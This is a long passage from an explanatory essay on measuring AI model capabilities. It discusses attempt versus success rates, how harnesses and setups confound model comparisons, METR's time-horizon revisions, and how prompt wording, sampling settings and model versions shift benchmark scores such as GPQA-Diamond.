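Suppose the evaluator gives A 200 tasks under each setup. A tries 125 under setup 1, 175 under setup 2 and 75 under setup 3, and solves 100, 140 and 60 of them. Its overall success rates are 50%, 70% and 30%, as in the table, but it solves 80% of the tasks it tries under every setup. The setups would then affect how often A tries a task, but not how often it succeeds when it tries. A model that tries every task but solves fewer under some setups could have the same three rates, so the success rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

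The distinction is useful for models that refuse requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning a model on human preferences often leaves a harmful ability intact and makes the model less likely to try to use it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly argues for measuring propensities separately from capabilities. For example, a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people is less likely to succeed at persuasion. A low success rate on a persuasion test could therefore reflect a lack of either skill or inclination.

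However, the conditional analysis also depends on the setup. Harding and Sharadin say that examples in the prompt can get a model to try the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success when it tries, so both t and q depend on C. The definition deals with this by requiring success under *some* background conditions, so whether a model has the ability depends on the best value of q across setups. Someone still has to decide which setups to include and how high a success rate counts as reliable.

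Tools make this decision harder. Suppose a harness includes a calculator, and the model passes it the two numbers to be added and copies the result. The answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording, so the output passes the behavioural test for trying to add. Whether the model can add now depends on whether the calculator is a background condition or part of a larger system with its own abilities. Harding and Sharadin accept that especially complex scaffolding can create a new model, but that does not settle how to treat a single calculator.

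Discarding outputs can also leave too little evidence. If a model tries only 10 of 200 tasks and solves nine, its success rate on the tasks it tried is 90%, but those ten may have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries only a narrow range of tasks. They also acknowledge that their behavioural test does not work for some abilities, such as translation, because any change to the input may be relevant. A model trained never to try to produce hate speech would be another difficult case, because it seems to lack the ability, yet perhaps it would succeed if it tried.

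On this account, a high success rate under one setup is good evidence of an ability if the evaluator can rule out coincidence, but a low rate may only mean that the evaluator has not found the right setup. Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness at the same effort. The higher score is evidence that Astra can play those games well, and the lower score is not evidence against this.

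Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models using the setup in which each does best, excluding setups in which it succeeds without trying. They contrast this with HELM, a 2022 evaluation framework whose developers deliberately gave every model the same prompts. On their approach, A is the more capable model in the example, with 0.70 to B's 0.58. This is reasonable for someone who can use setup 2, but a user limited to setup 3 would get much worse results from A.

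### The difference made by swapping models

Zhu and colleagues consider two models that score 62 and 58 on an agent benchmark under the same setup. They regard the four-point difference as evidence about the models, but only within that setup. The quantity of interest is no longer a success rate but a difference:

s(A, C) − s(B, C)

They compare testing models in the same harness with testing two aircraft wings in a wind tunnel. Engineers keep the airflow and mounting the same, so they can attribute any difference in the measurements to the wings. The measurements still apply only to the conditions in the tunnel. If each developer builds its own harness, the comparison is more like a Formula 1 race, where a faster lap might come from the engine, the driver, the tyres or the strategy.

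The method answers a clear causal question without a theory of abilities. In the invented example, however, replacing B with A changes the success rate by −5 points under setup 1, +12 under setup 2 and −24 under setup 3. This variation is an *interaction*, the part of a score difference that arises because a setup helps some models more than others. For example, moving from setup 1 to setup 2 adds 20 points for A but only three for B. So the model's contribution also depends on C, unless the difference between A and B is the same under every setup.

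A setup can favour one model even when it is the same for all of them. Zhu and colleagues note that programs which extract tool requests from a model's text are often specific to one model. A shared harness could recognise model B's usual format and reject model A's, and the evaluator would then count some of A's correct actions as failures. The comparison would be accurate for that harness but a poor guide to which model is better at the task.

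Swapping models also doesn't show how to divide a score between the model and the harness. Removing the model from A's configuration under setup 2 would reduce the success rate from 70% to zero, but so would removing the harness, because the model cannot open files or run tests by itself. By this measure each accounts for the whole 70%, so it makes little sense to ask how many points belong to the model.

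An evaluator who has observed 140 successes in 200 trials of A under setup 2 can therefore claim that this configuration has a success rate of about 70%, and that A can solve tasks of this kind, provided the successes were not coincidental. With similar data for B, the evaluator can add that A's success rate under setup 2 is about 12 percentage points higher than B's. But the data do not give a success rate for A in general, because that would also depend on which setups the evaluator chose to include and how they weighted them.

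### How far the reference-class analogy holds

No published work appears to treat AI evaluation scores as a case of the reference-class problem, so the comparison is an inference from the philosophy and AI literatures, not an established position. Two existing works come close. Roth and Tolbert apply the reference-class problem to machine learning, but to the predictions models make about individuals rather than the scores models receive. Reynolds asks when a benchmark result supports a claim about new cases, but he starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction instead.

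One trial of A under setup 2 likewise belongs to three classes: all trials of A, all trials under setup 2, and all trials of A under setup 2. If an evaluator ran both models equally often under all three setups, the expected success rates in these classes would be 50%, 64% and 70%. All three could be correct, just as John Smith's chances of survival differed between Englishmen and consumptives. A's success rate is incompletely specified without a setup, as Smith's probability of survival is without a class.

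Hájek's solution to the metaphysical problem also applies here, because s(M, C) is conditional on a model, a setup and a task population. A's 0.70 and 0.30 are therefore different quantities and do not conflict.

Evaluators have a large advantage over life insurers, though, because they can rerun a setup or change one component while keeping the others fixed. If people with tuberculosis die younger, an insurer has to consider whether poverty or poor housing explains part of the difference. If an evaluator changes only the harness, any change in score beyond chance is due to the harness.

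Unlike Smith's doctor in the Madeira example, the evaluator can also often fill gaps in the data. If they have tested A with a new prompt and, separately, with a larger budget, they can run A with both.

Cost limits how many setups can be tested. Four prompts, three temperatures, three harnesses and three budgets make 108 setups, and running 200 trials of each would take 21,600 trials per model. Some setups also can't be repeated exactly. As Zhu and colleagues point out, live web search results change over time, so two runs of the same agent may get different evidence.

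The analogy also shows a limit of controlling the setup. Writing down C settles which class the trials belong to, but not whether that class is the right one for someone who wants to use the model elsewhere.

### Predicting success in someone else's setup

A user wants to know s(M, C′), the model's score with their own setup C′ on their own tasks. The published score is s(M, C) on the evaluator's tasks. Like the insurer, the user has statistics for several classes and a case that fits none of them perfectly.

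Combining published results can produce badly wrong predictions. Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B under setup 1, where they score 0.50 and 0.55, but tests only B under setups 2 and 3. Compared with setup 1, B scores three points higher under setup 2 and one point lower under setup 3, so a user might expect A to score 0.53 and 0.49. A's true scores are 0.70 and 0.30. The user assumed that a change of setup affects both models equally, and B's results alone could not show that this assumption was false.

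The choice of tasks raises the same problem. Stanford University's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes between generalising a benchmark result to more questions of the same kind and generalising it to other formats and conditions of use. A model might score 95% on medical questions from textbooks but do worse in a clinic, where questions are messier and information can be ambiguous. Testing it on more textbook questions would make the 95% more precise but would not show how well the model does in the clinic.

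Reynolds explains the difficulty using Goodman's puzzle. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each also fits a made-up category, "grue", which covers emeralds already examined and found green, as well as emeralds not yet examined that are blue. The two categories lead to different predictions about the next emerald. Similarly, a model's correct answers might show skill at "legal reasoning" or only at "answering legal questions when the relevant texts are supplied". Both descriptions fit every item on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model will work for a lawyer who needs it to find the texts itself.

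Reichenbach's rule would have the user take the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Suppose a user plans to run A on French documents, in a particular harness, with a limit of ten steps. The following figures are invented:

| Class of trials | Successes | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials of A | 1,200 of 2,000 | 60% | 1.1 points |
| A in the user's harness | 140 of 200 | 70% | 3.2 points |
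| A in the user's harness, on French documents, with ten steps | 5 of 12 | 42% | 14.2 points |

The last class matches the user's conditions best, but 12 trials are too few to give a reliable rate. A rough interval of two standard errors runs from 13% to 70%, which includes the rate for all published trials. Under the rule, the user therefore goes back to the 200 trials in the same harness, most of which may have used English documents and a larger budget. If another harness also has 200 trials on French documents, the user has two competing classes, as Smith's doctor did.

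Another approach is to predict success on each task from the task's features. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tests programs called assessors, which estimate whether a particular model will succeed at a particular task. One of them uses 19 ratings of what the task demands. The assessors performed strongly on tasks from the same distribution as their training data. Assessors are a prediction method in Höltgen's sense, and users can check their calibration on the tasks they care about. But the 19 ratings describe only the task, so they are not enough by themselves to predict the effect of a different harness.

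The most direct solution is for the user to run more trials under their own conditions. With 100 trials, the standard error is at most five percentage points. Harding and Sharadin's idea of a *deployment-specific* ability suggests that the user hold fixed whatever they will not be able to change, such as a provider's content filter, and vary what they can, which for a web application may be only the prompt.

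Reynolds calls this *replacement*, because the local trials replace an inference from the benchmark. In his constructed example, a law firm wants an AI system to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. It tests 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about periods of notice, and finds serious defects in one reviewed memo about termination clauses (0.5%) and 18 about periods of notice (9%). The pooled rate is 4.75%, which would lead the firm to reject the system for both kinds of request, although it performs well enough on termination clauses.

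The firm also tests the termination requests with irrelevant cases added to the search results, and finds two defective memos in 200. The upper confidence bound is 3.11%, just above the limit, so Reynolds counts the result as unresolved. Including the 200 ordinary memos would give three defects in 400 and, if all the trials were independent, lower the bound to about 1.9%. But that bound would apply to a mixture of ordinary and altered searches, and the firm wanted to know the defect rate for the altered ones.

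These trials do not show that the benchmark predicted the firm's results, because the firm tested only one system. It would have to compare several to find out whether higher benchmark scores go with fewer defects. The firm also ran the 400 requests on only one configuration of that system. If the provider later updates the model or the firm rebuilds its legal database, the firm needs either new trials or a reason to think the change makes no difference.

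## Choosing the claim and deciding what to hold fixed

Evaluators have to choose a setup before they run any trials, and the right one depends on what they want to claim. A setup that compares two models fairly may show neither at its best. Once evaluators know what they want to claim, they can decide which parts of the setup to hold fixed and which can vary.

### Candidate boundary and condition policy

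Zhu and colleagues divide this choice into two decisions. The *candidate boundary* separates what the evaluator is comparing from the test conditions. The candidate can be a model alone or a complete agent system, which also includes the harness, prompts and memory. The *condition policy* sets whether the evaluator keeps each condition outside the boundary fixed, matches it across candidates or varies it over a range chosen in advance.

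Matching is useful when candidates cannot take identical inputs. Suppose a harness offers a search tool with an optional date field. Under OpenAI's strict format for tool requests, the evaluator must mark every field as required and let optional ones take an empty value. Google's Gemini has its own restrictions on tool descriptions. The evaluator may therefore need two descriptions of the same tool, and should publish the rules for translating between them.

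There are four classes of comparison, because there are two kinds of candidate and each can be tested under constant or varied conditions. Zhu and colleagues use scores of 62 and 58 as an example. The table shows how each class could produce those scores and what an evaluator could then claim.

| Candidate | Conditions | Where 62 and 58 come from | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Constant | Two models in the same harness | Model 1 outperformed model 2 in this harness |
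| Model | Varied | One model in two harnesses | The model scored between 58 and 62 across these harnesses |
| Agent system | Constant | Two developers' agents, each with its own harness, under the same external rules | System 1 outperformed system 2 under these rules |
| Agent system | Varied | One developer's agent, with live web search and with a saved copy of the web | The system scored between 58 and 62 across these two conditions |

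A reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell which of these claims the evaluator tested. For example, system 1 could win with the weaker model if its harness is good enough. The difference could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4.9 points with 200 independent trials per score.

The candidate boundary also determines what a change of setup tests. Rewording the prompt tests a model's robustness, because the prompt lies outside the model, but if the candidate is an agent system that comes with its own prompt, rewording that prompt changes the system itself rather than testing its robustness.

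Any other systematic difference is a confound. If an evaluator gave both models live web search but ran model 1 in March and model 2 in June, changes in the search results might account for some of the four-point gap.

Zhu and colleagues want an evaluation to answer four questions before it reports a score:

1. Is the candidate a model tested through a reference harness, or a complete agent system?
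2. Which components does the evaluator fix, which belong to the candidate, and which does the evaluator vary?
3. Does the result compare candidates under one set of conditions, or does it claim that a finding holds across several?
4. Which other results come from compatible candidates and conditions?

By these criteria, readers can use GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness to compare it with other models. Its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter is closer to a result for a complete system.

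Zhu and colleagues would rank models tested in a shared harness separately from complete systems, because the model that leads in the shared harness may not be the one behind the best complete system. They also acknowledge that an evaluation can have a clear boundary and policy and still be invalid. The tasks may test the skill poorly, or the model may have seen the answers in training.

### Capability claims and controlled comparisons

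OpenAI sorts evaluations by the claim they are meant to support. It distinguishes claims about safeguards, capability under strong elicitation, and controlled comparison. *Elicitation* means trying to find a setup in which the model shows what it can do.

To claim capability under strong elicitation is to claim that a system can complete a type of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance. The evaluator should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. The report should describe these choices, give the cost, and explain why the setup is a credible proxy for the capability.

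In a controlled comparison, the claim is that one system outperforms another on the same tasks, with the same scoring and budget. The evaluator can use one harness for every system, or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance to give each system a reasonable chance.

A controlled comparison is therefore close to what Zhu and colleagues call a comparison of models under fixed conditions. A capability claim doesn't fit their scheme as neatly, because it needs only one candidate. If an evaluator compares two models, each in its own best setup, the result is a comparison of systems, and OpenAI asks evaluators to label it as one.

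A low score means different things under the two claims. *Under-elicitation* occurs when the setup prevents a model from reaching a score it could otherwise reach. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" in a capability evaluation, because the score does not measure the capability in the claim. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness used compaction, so testing it without compaction would have understated what it could do.

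Even a serious elicitation effort can understate what a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cybersecurity evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance was still improving at the highest budget. In such cases, OpenAI recommends that the report call the result a lower bound and state the harness and budget. For example, a report could accurately say that "the model solved 40% of the tasks in this harness with 100 million tokens", but that result would not show that 40% is the most the model can solve.

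A controlled comparison can validly report a score below a model's best, because its claim covers only the shared setup. The comparison becomes misleading when the setup lowers one model's score more than another's and readers take the result as a general ranking.

### A shared harness or one tuned to each model

A shared harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but it can still favour one of them. Suppose a harness drops old messages, and model A depends heavily on its earlier notes while model B does not. The invented scores below show what could happen.

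| Harness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, cuts off old messages | 58 | 62 |
| Tuned to each model | 75 | 64 |

The shared harness understates A's score by 17 points and B's by two. B's four-point lead is correct for that harness, but it would mislead a company that plans to build a better one.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give a more general reason to expect such differences. A harness that makes models check their own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. They accept evaluations with one locked harness as valid, but only as a ranking under that harness. They also accept testing every model in several harnesses and reporting how much the results vary. They consider it essential to disclose the harness in either case.

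Tuning the harness to each model reduces under-elicitation but creates a risk that Epoch AI calls hill-climbing. An evaluator changes the prompt or tools, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Some changes will improve the model's work in general, but others will help only on the tasks in the test or will appear to help by chance.

Unequal effort makes this worse. Suppose two models each have a true success rate of 60% under every version of a harness. An evaluator tries ten versions for one model and two for the other, runs 200 independent trials of each version, and reports each model's best result. The expected scores are about 65% and 62%, a gap of roughly three points that exists only because the evaluator tried more versions for the first model.

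One safeguard is to tune on different tasks from those that produce the final score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this when measuring how long a task models can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a harness and fix spurious failures, and then run the model on a separate, larger test set. This prevents them from fitting the harness directly to the test tasks, but it does not ensure that every model gets equal attention.

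METR's approach lies between a single shared harness and full tuning. OpenAI cites it as an example of an appropriately fixed setup, because METR uses the same tasks, scoring and analysis, with a small set of reusable harnesses. But when METR picks a different harness for each model, the results partly depend on how well it picks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR's earlier measurements used one harness for most models and a slightly modified version for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. A report should therefore name the harness for each model, even when all the results appear on one chart.

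Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for assessing the most that current AI can do. Both options take extra engineering work and involve trade-offs, particularly in how easily others can reproduce the results.

Comparing systems on a fixed harness is sensible, but a developer's own product is a questionable choice. OpenAI, for example, suggests its open-source coding agent, Codex CLI, as a possible fixed harness. If such a product suits its developer's models, a rival model may score poorly because it works badly with the harness. An evaluator who chooses a developer's harness should test at least one other before concluding that the developer's model is better.

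A more basic objection is that separating the model from the harness is artificial, because people use them together. A company that buys a coding agent gets the model, tools and recovery logic as one product. On this view, evaluators should test products and stop trying to score models separately. Zhang and colleagues give this view some support, arguing that current scores are well defined only as properties of an agent, and that most reports lack the evidence needed to use them to compare models.

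Zhu and colleagues agree that evaluators should test whole products when deciding which product to deploy, but argue that such a test cannot show whether a better score came from a better model or better engineering. Testing a different model inside a product built for one model may only measure compatibility. To isolate the effect of changing the model, evaluators still need to declare a reference harness and apply it to every candidate model. The harness need not be neutral, as long as the report describes it and limits the claim to results under that harness.

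Despite this reply, a buyer choosing between two finished products should look at results for those products, under a budget and rules like their own, rather than at a model score. A controlled comparison is more useful to a developer who can replace the model but has to keep the rest of the software. The most relevant reference harness is the developer's own, even if it favours one model, because any mismatch between model and harness will also affect the finished product.

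### Keeping a series comparable when the setup changes

An evaluator who tracks progress over several years cannot keep everything fixed. Tasks become too easy for newer models, software becomes obsolete, and staff find errors. Adding new scores to an old chart then mixes changes in the models with changes in the test.

Zhu and colleagues recommend a *bridge evaluation*, which tests some candidates, the anchors, under both the old and new setups. If the anchors' scores shift by similar amounts and keep the same order, the evaluator can present the two versions as a linked series with version labels. Otherwise, the results belong in separate comparisons.

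METR faced this problem with its *time horizon*, the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person takes. For a task that takes a person time t, METR models the probability of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. METR estimates h and β separately for each model from that model's results on the whole set of tasks.

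In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228, and it revised 53 tasks. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute.

METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from the first version. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

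METR left out models that were no longer available, needed a substantially different harness or had been far from the frontier when they came out. These omissions can make comparisons across versions misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 has a horizon of 114 minutes in the first version and no value in METR's comparison table for the second. OpenAI's o3 went from 94 minutes in the first version to 121 in the second. Someone who took the latest figure for each model would put o3 ahead, although Opus 4.1 led under the first version.

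To separate the effects of the tasks and the software, METR ran several models with both. The table gives the estimated horizons in minutes. A dash means METR's comparison has no value for that combination.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
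| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, the horizon was 19 minutes lower with Inspect on the old tasks, then 50 minutes higher with the new tasks. These estimates are rough, and the interval around the 270-minute estimate runs from 106 to 1,258 minutes.

Comparing the same tasks under both frameworks can detect smaller differences. In that comparison, GPT-4o and o3 performed significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks. On the new tasks, however, o3's estimated horizon was three minutes longer with Inspect. An evaluator therefore could not convert old results to Inspect by subtracting a fixed number of minutes or a fixed percentage from every model's horizon. METR attributes most of the change between versions to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the software.

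The result is mixed by Zhu and colleagues' criteria. The seven models with values for both versions in METR's table keep the same order, but their horizons change by between −57% and +55%. The estimated doubling time of the horizon for models released since 2023 also fell from 165 to 131 days, because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different quantities.

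METR's numbers changed again on 3 March 2026, when it corrected a statistical mistake. Its analysis had penalized steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. The formula gives a horizon of 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours if the slope β is 1 and about 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. Horizons for strong models are especially sensitive to the slope because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where their success rate falls to 50%. A report that compares scores over time therefore has to state the version of the analysis as well as the tasks and harness.

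How much these choices matter depends on whether the claim is about the length of the horizon or its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time was stable only under the changes in that analysis, and METR's new tasks had moved its own post-2023 estimate of the doubling time by about 21%.

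By May 2026, models had become too capable for this suite too, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged whether the designs were useful. Results on these tasks need a separate comparison with earlier models, because both the work and the scoring differ from those of the automatically scored tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

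## Recording prompts, sampling settings and model access

Even a simple question-and-answer test depends on a dozen choices about how the evaluator words the questions and accesses the model. GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 multiple-choice science questions mentioned earlier, is a good example because little else varies between evaluations. It needs no tools, and every evaluator uses the same questions with the same four possible answers.

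### Four ways to ask a GPQA-Diamond question

The benchmark's creators published code for running it, but evaluators now usually write their own version inside a larger library that runs many benchmarks. Epoch AI compared four of these libraries. Each puts different text around the questions, and their default temperatures range from 0.0 to 1.0.

| Library | Wording around the question | System prompt | Default temperature |
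|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer, lists the choices, ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line of the form "Answer: $LETTER" | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Gives the question and choices, then asks for A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
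| Groq's openbench | Asks for the same last line as simple-evals, but not for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

In simple-evals, the default *system prompt*, or system message, depends on the model. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get the same short sentence as in openbench, two Claude models get a long one, and reasoning models get no system prompt.

The *question template* is the fixed wording around each question. Even a copied template can be ambiguous. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026), a paper on model training, uses the simple-evals wording and adds a note that the dollar sign is literal, so a correct last line would be "Answer: $B". Someone else might read it as a placeholder marker and expect "Answer: B". If the scorer accepts only one of these forms, it will mark some correct answers wrong.

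Some evaluators also put *worked examples* (questions with their answers) before the real question. These show the model the expected format and sometimes a way of reasoning. None of the four templates includes any.

Finally, a *chat template* combines all the messages into the single text that the network receives, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. The serving software often applies it, so the evaluator may never see the result. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that the program Ollama added an extra token marking the beginning of the text, even though they had applied the template themselves and set Ollama to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing that token raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 4.6 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 8.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

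When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A six-point difference would equal two standard errors only with about 400 questions per setting, twice as many as the benchmark has. This calculation treats the two scores as independent, and comparing the answers question by question would be more sensitive. But the prompt and temperature could still have a real effect of two or three points, which is as large as many of the gaps between models that developers advertise.

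### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

In 2023, differences between implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, caused a public dispute. Meta's LLaMA scored lower on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, than in Meta's own paper. Analytics India Magazine reported that critics called the published score irreproducible, while researcher Yao Fu retested LLaMA with plain prompts and found that it beat Falcon, a rival model.

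Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU on the same models: the original code, EleutherAI's library and Stanford's HELM framework. Contributors to EleutherAI's library also corrected a fault in how it split text into tokens, which had put LLaMA at a disadvantage. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticised developers for still reporting scores with non-standard prompting, and published results with standardised prompts, along with every raw prompt and answer.

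Meanwhile, researchers had begun to vary prompts deliberately. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites Sclar and colleagues' finding that small changes in capitalization, spacing or separators can significantly affect performance. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, in about 6.5 million instances. The wording changed both the scores and the ranking of the models, according to tairc's newsletter essay *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*.

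Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The conventional scoring method they examined for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, rather than using its written answer. With this method, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

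Rigid scoring does not explain all of the differences between templates. With the second model as judge, the average rank correlation between templates for four open models on GPQA-Diamond rose from 0.15 to 0.50, where 1 would mean that every template ranks the models identically. Hua and colleagues also had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions. For 48% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the model answered correctly, although such changes can largely cancel out in the average, especially if the model is guessing.

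Two 2026 papers on commercial models reach different conclusions. Romanou and colleagues altered the text of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including GPQA, without changing the correct answers. They then took the largest drop within each group of alterations and averaged it over the benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
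|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |

A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. However, each score comes from one run, and picking the largest drop in each group exaggerates the effect, just as picking the best of several setups inflates a score. Typos and merged words also test how a model copes with careless users, whereas choosing between two clean templates is closer to paraphrasing.

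Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that the prompt's instructions had almost no effect on accuracy. He gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three prompts: a plain question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Accuracy varied by 0.2 points across the prompts for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. An equivalence test confirmed that any differences for these two models were smaller than two points.

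Both models scored about 98%, which leaves little room for a better prompt to help. But two small models that scored between 56% and 64% also varied by no more than 1.5 points, so high scores are probably not the whole explanation. Ku let GPT-5 reason before answering, while Romanou and colleagues restricted it to minimal reasoning. This difference may explain some of the disagreement but is unlikely to explain all of it, because step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

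A prompt's effect also has to be compared with the differences between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with a generic, a standard and a more specific prompt. The median model's overall score moved by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. However, scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places.

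For a reasoning model on a clean multiple-choice test, the template probably matters little unless the reported gap is only a few points. It matters more for models that answer without reasoning and for strict scorers. Readers can judge which case applies only if the evaluator publishes the full template.

### Sampling settings and output length

At a *temperature* of T, a token has a weight of p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. The serving software rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the first rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

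With a *top-p* of 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90% and ignores the rest. Lower values of either setting make the output more predictable but not always better, since a model may repeat itself when it always picks the most likely token.

Default settings that the evaluator never chose can affect results as much as deliberate choices. Ollama applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, but mathematical reasoning often requires repeating the same numbers and terms. When Pape and colleagues turned the penalty off, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, gained 11.7 points on GSM8K but only 1.5 on GPQA-Diamond.

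Some developers no longer let users control sampling settings. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that specify temperature or top-p. The evaluators therefore used the provider's default sampling and said so.

They set the *reasoning effort* to "high" for both Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each provider has its own parameter for this, and "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both. This setting can have a large effect. In Ku's tests, switching off reasoning lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 by up to eight points.

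The *maximum output length* can cut a response off before the model states its answer, and reasoning often counts towards the limit. In the evaluation of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit was 24,000 tokens. For Claude, this included both reasoning and reply, so a long enough chain of thought would leave no readable answer. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly.

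Evaluators may also force the output into a fixed structure. *Think Fast* (2026), which measured what models can do without written reasoning, did this where more than 5% of a model's answers included reasoning despite the instruction not to. For Claude Opus 4.7, the constraint lowered the score on one benchmark and slightly raised it on two others.

Most published results lack these details. tairc describes a June 2026 preprint, *Evaluation Cards*, that examined more than 101,000 reported results. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the records and the maximum output length from 95.6%.

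### Model version, provider and API

A product name may refer to different weights at different times. Some providers offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same, and requesting one of these is called *pinning*. Romanou and colleagues, for example, used gpt-5-2025-08-07. The identifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in the evaluation above have no date, but the paper gives the query dates, 29 July and 4 August 2026. If a provider later changes what a name refers to, readers can at least tell from the query date which results came before the change.

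Pinning a model version does not help once the provider withdraws it. *Think Fast* included GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in its comparison, but neither was still publicly available, so it used two related OpenAI models instead. A chart that labels those results "GPT-3" and "GPT-3.5" needs a note saying that they come from substitutes.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and many companies sell access to such models. An evaluator can choose a provider directly or use a router, which passes requests on to one. To test how much the choice of provider matters, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. OpenRouter, one of the routers tested, donated the credits for the experiments on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

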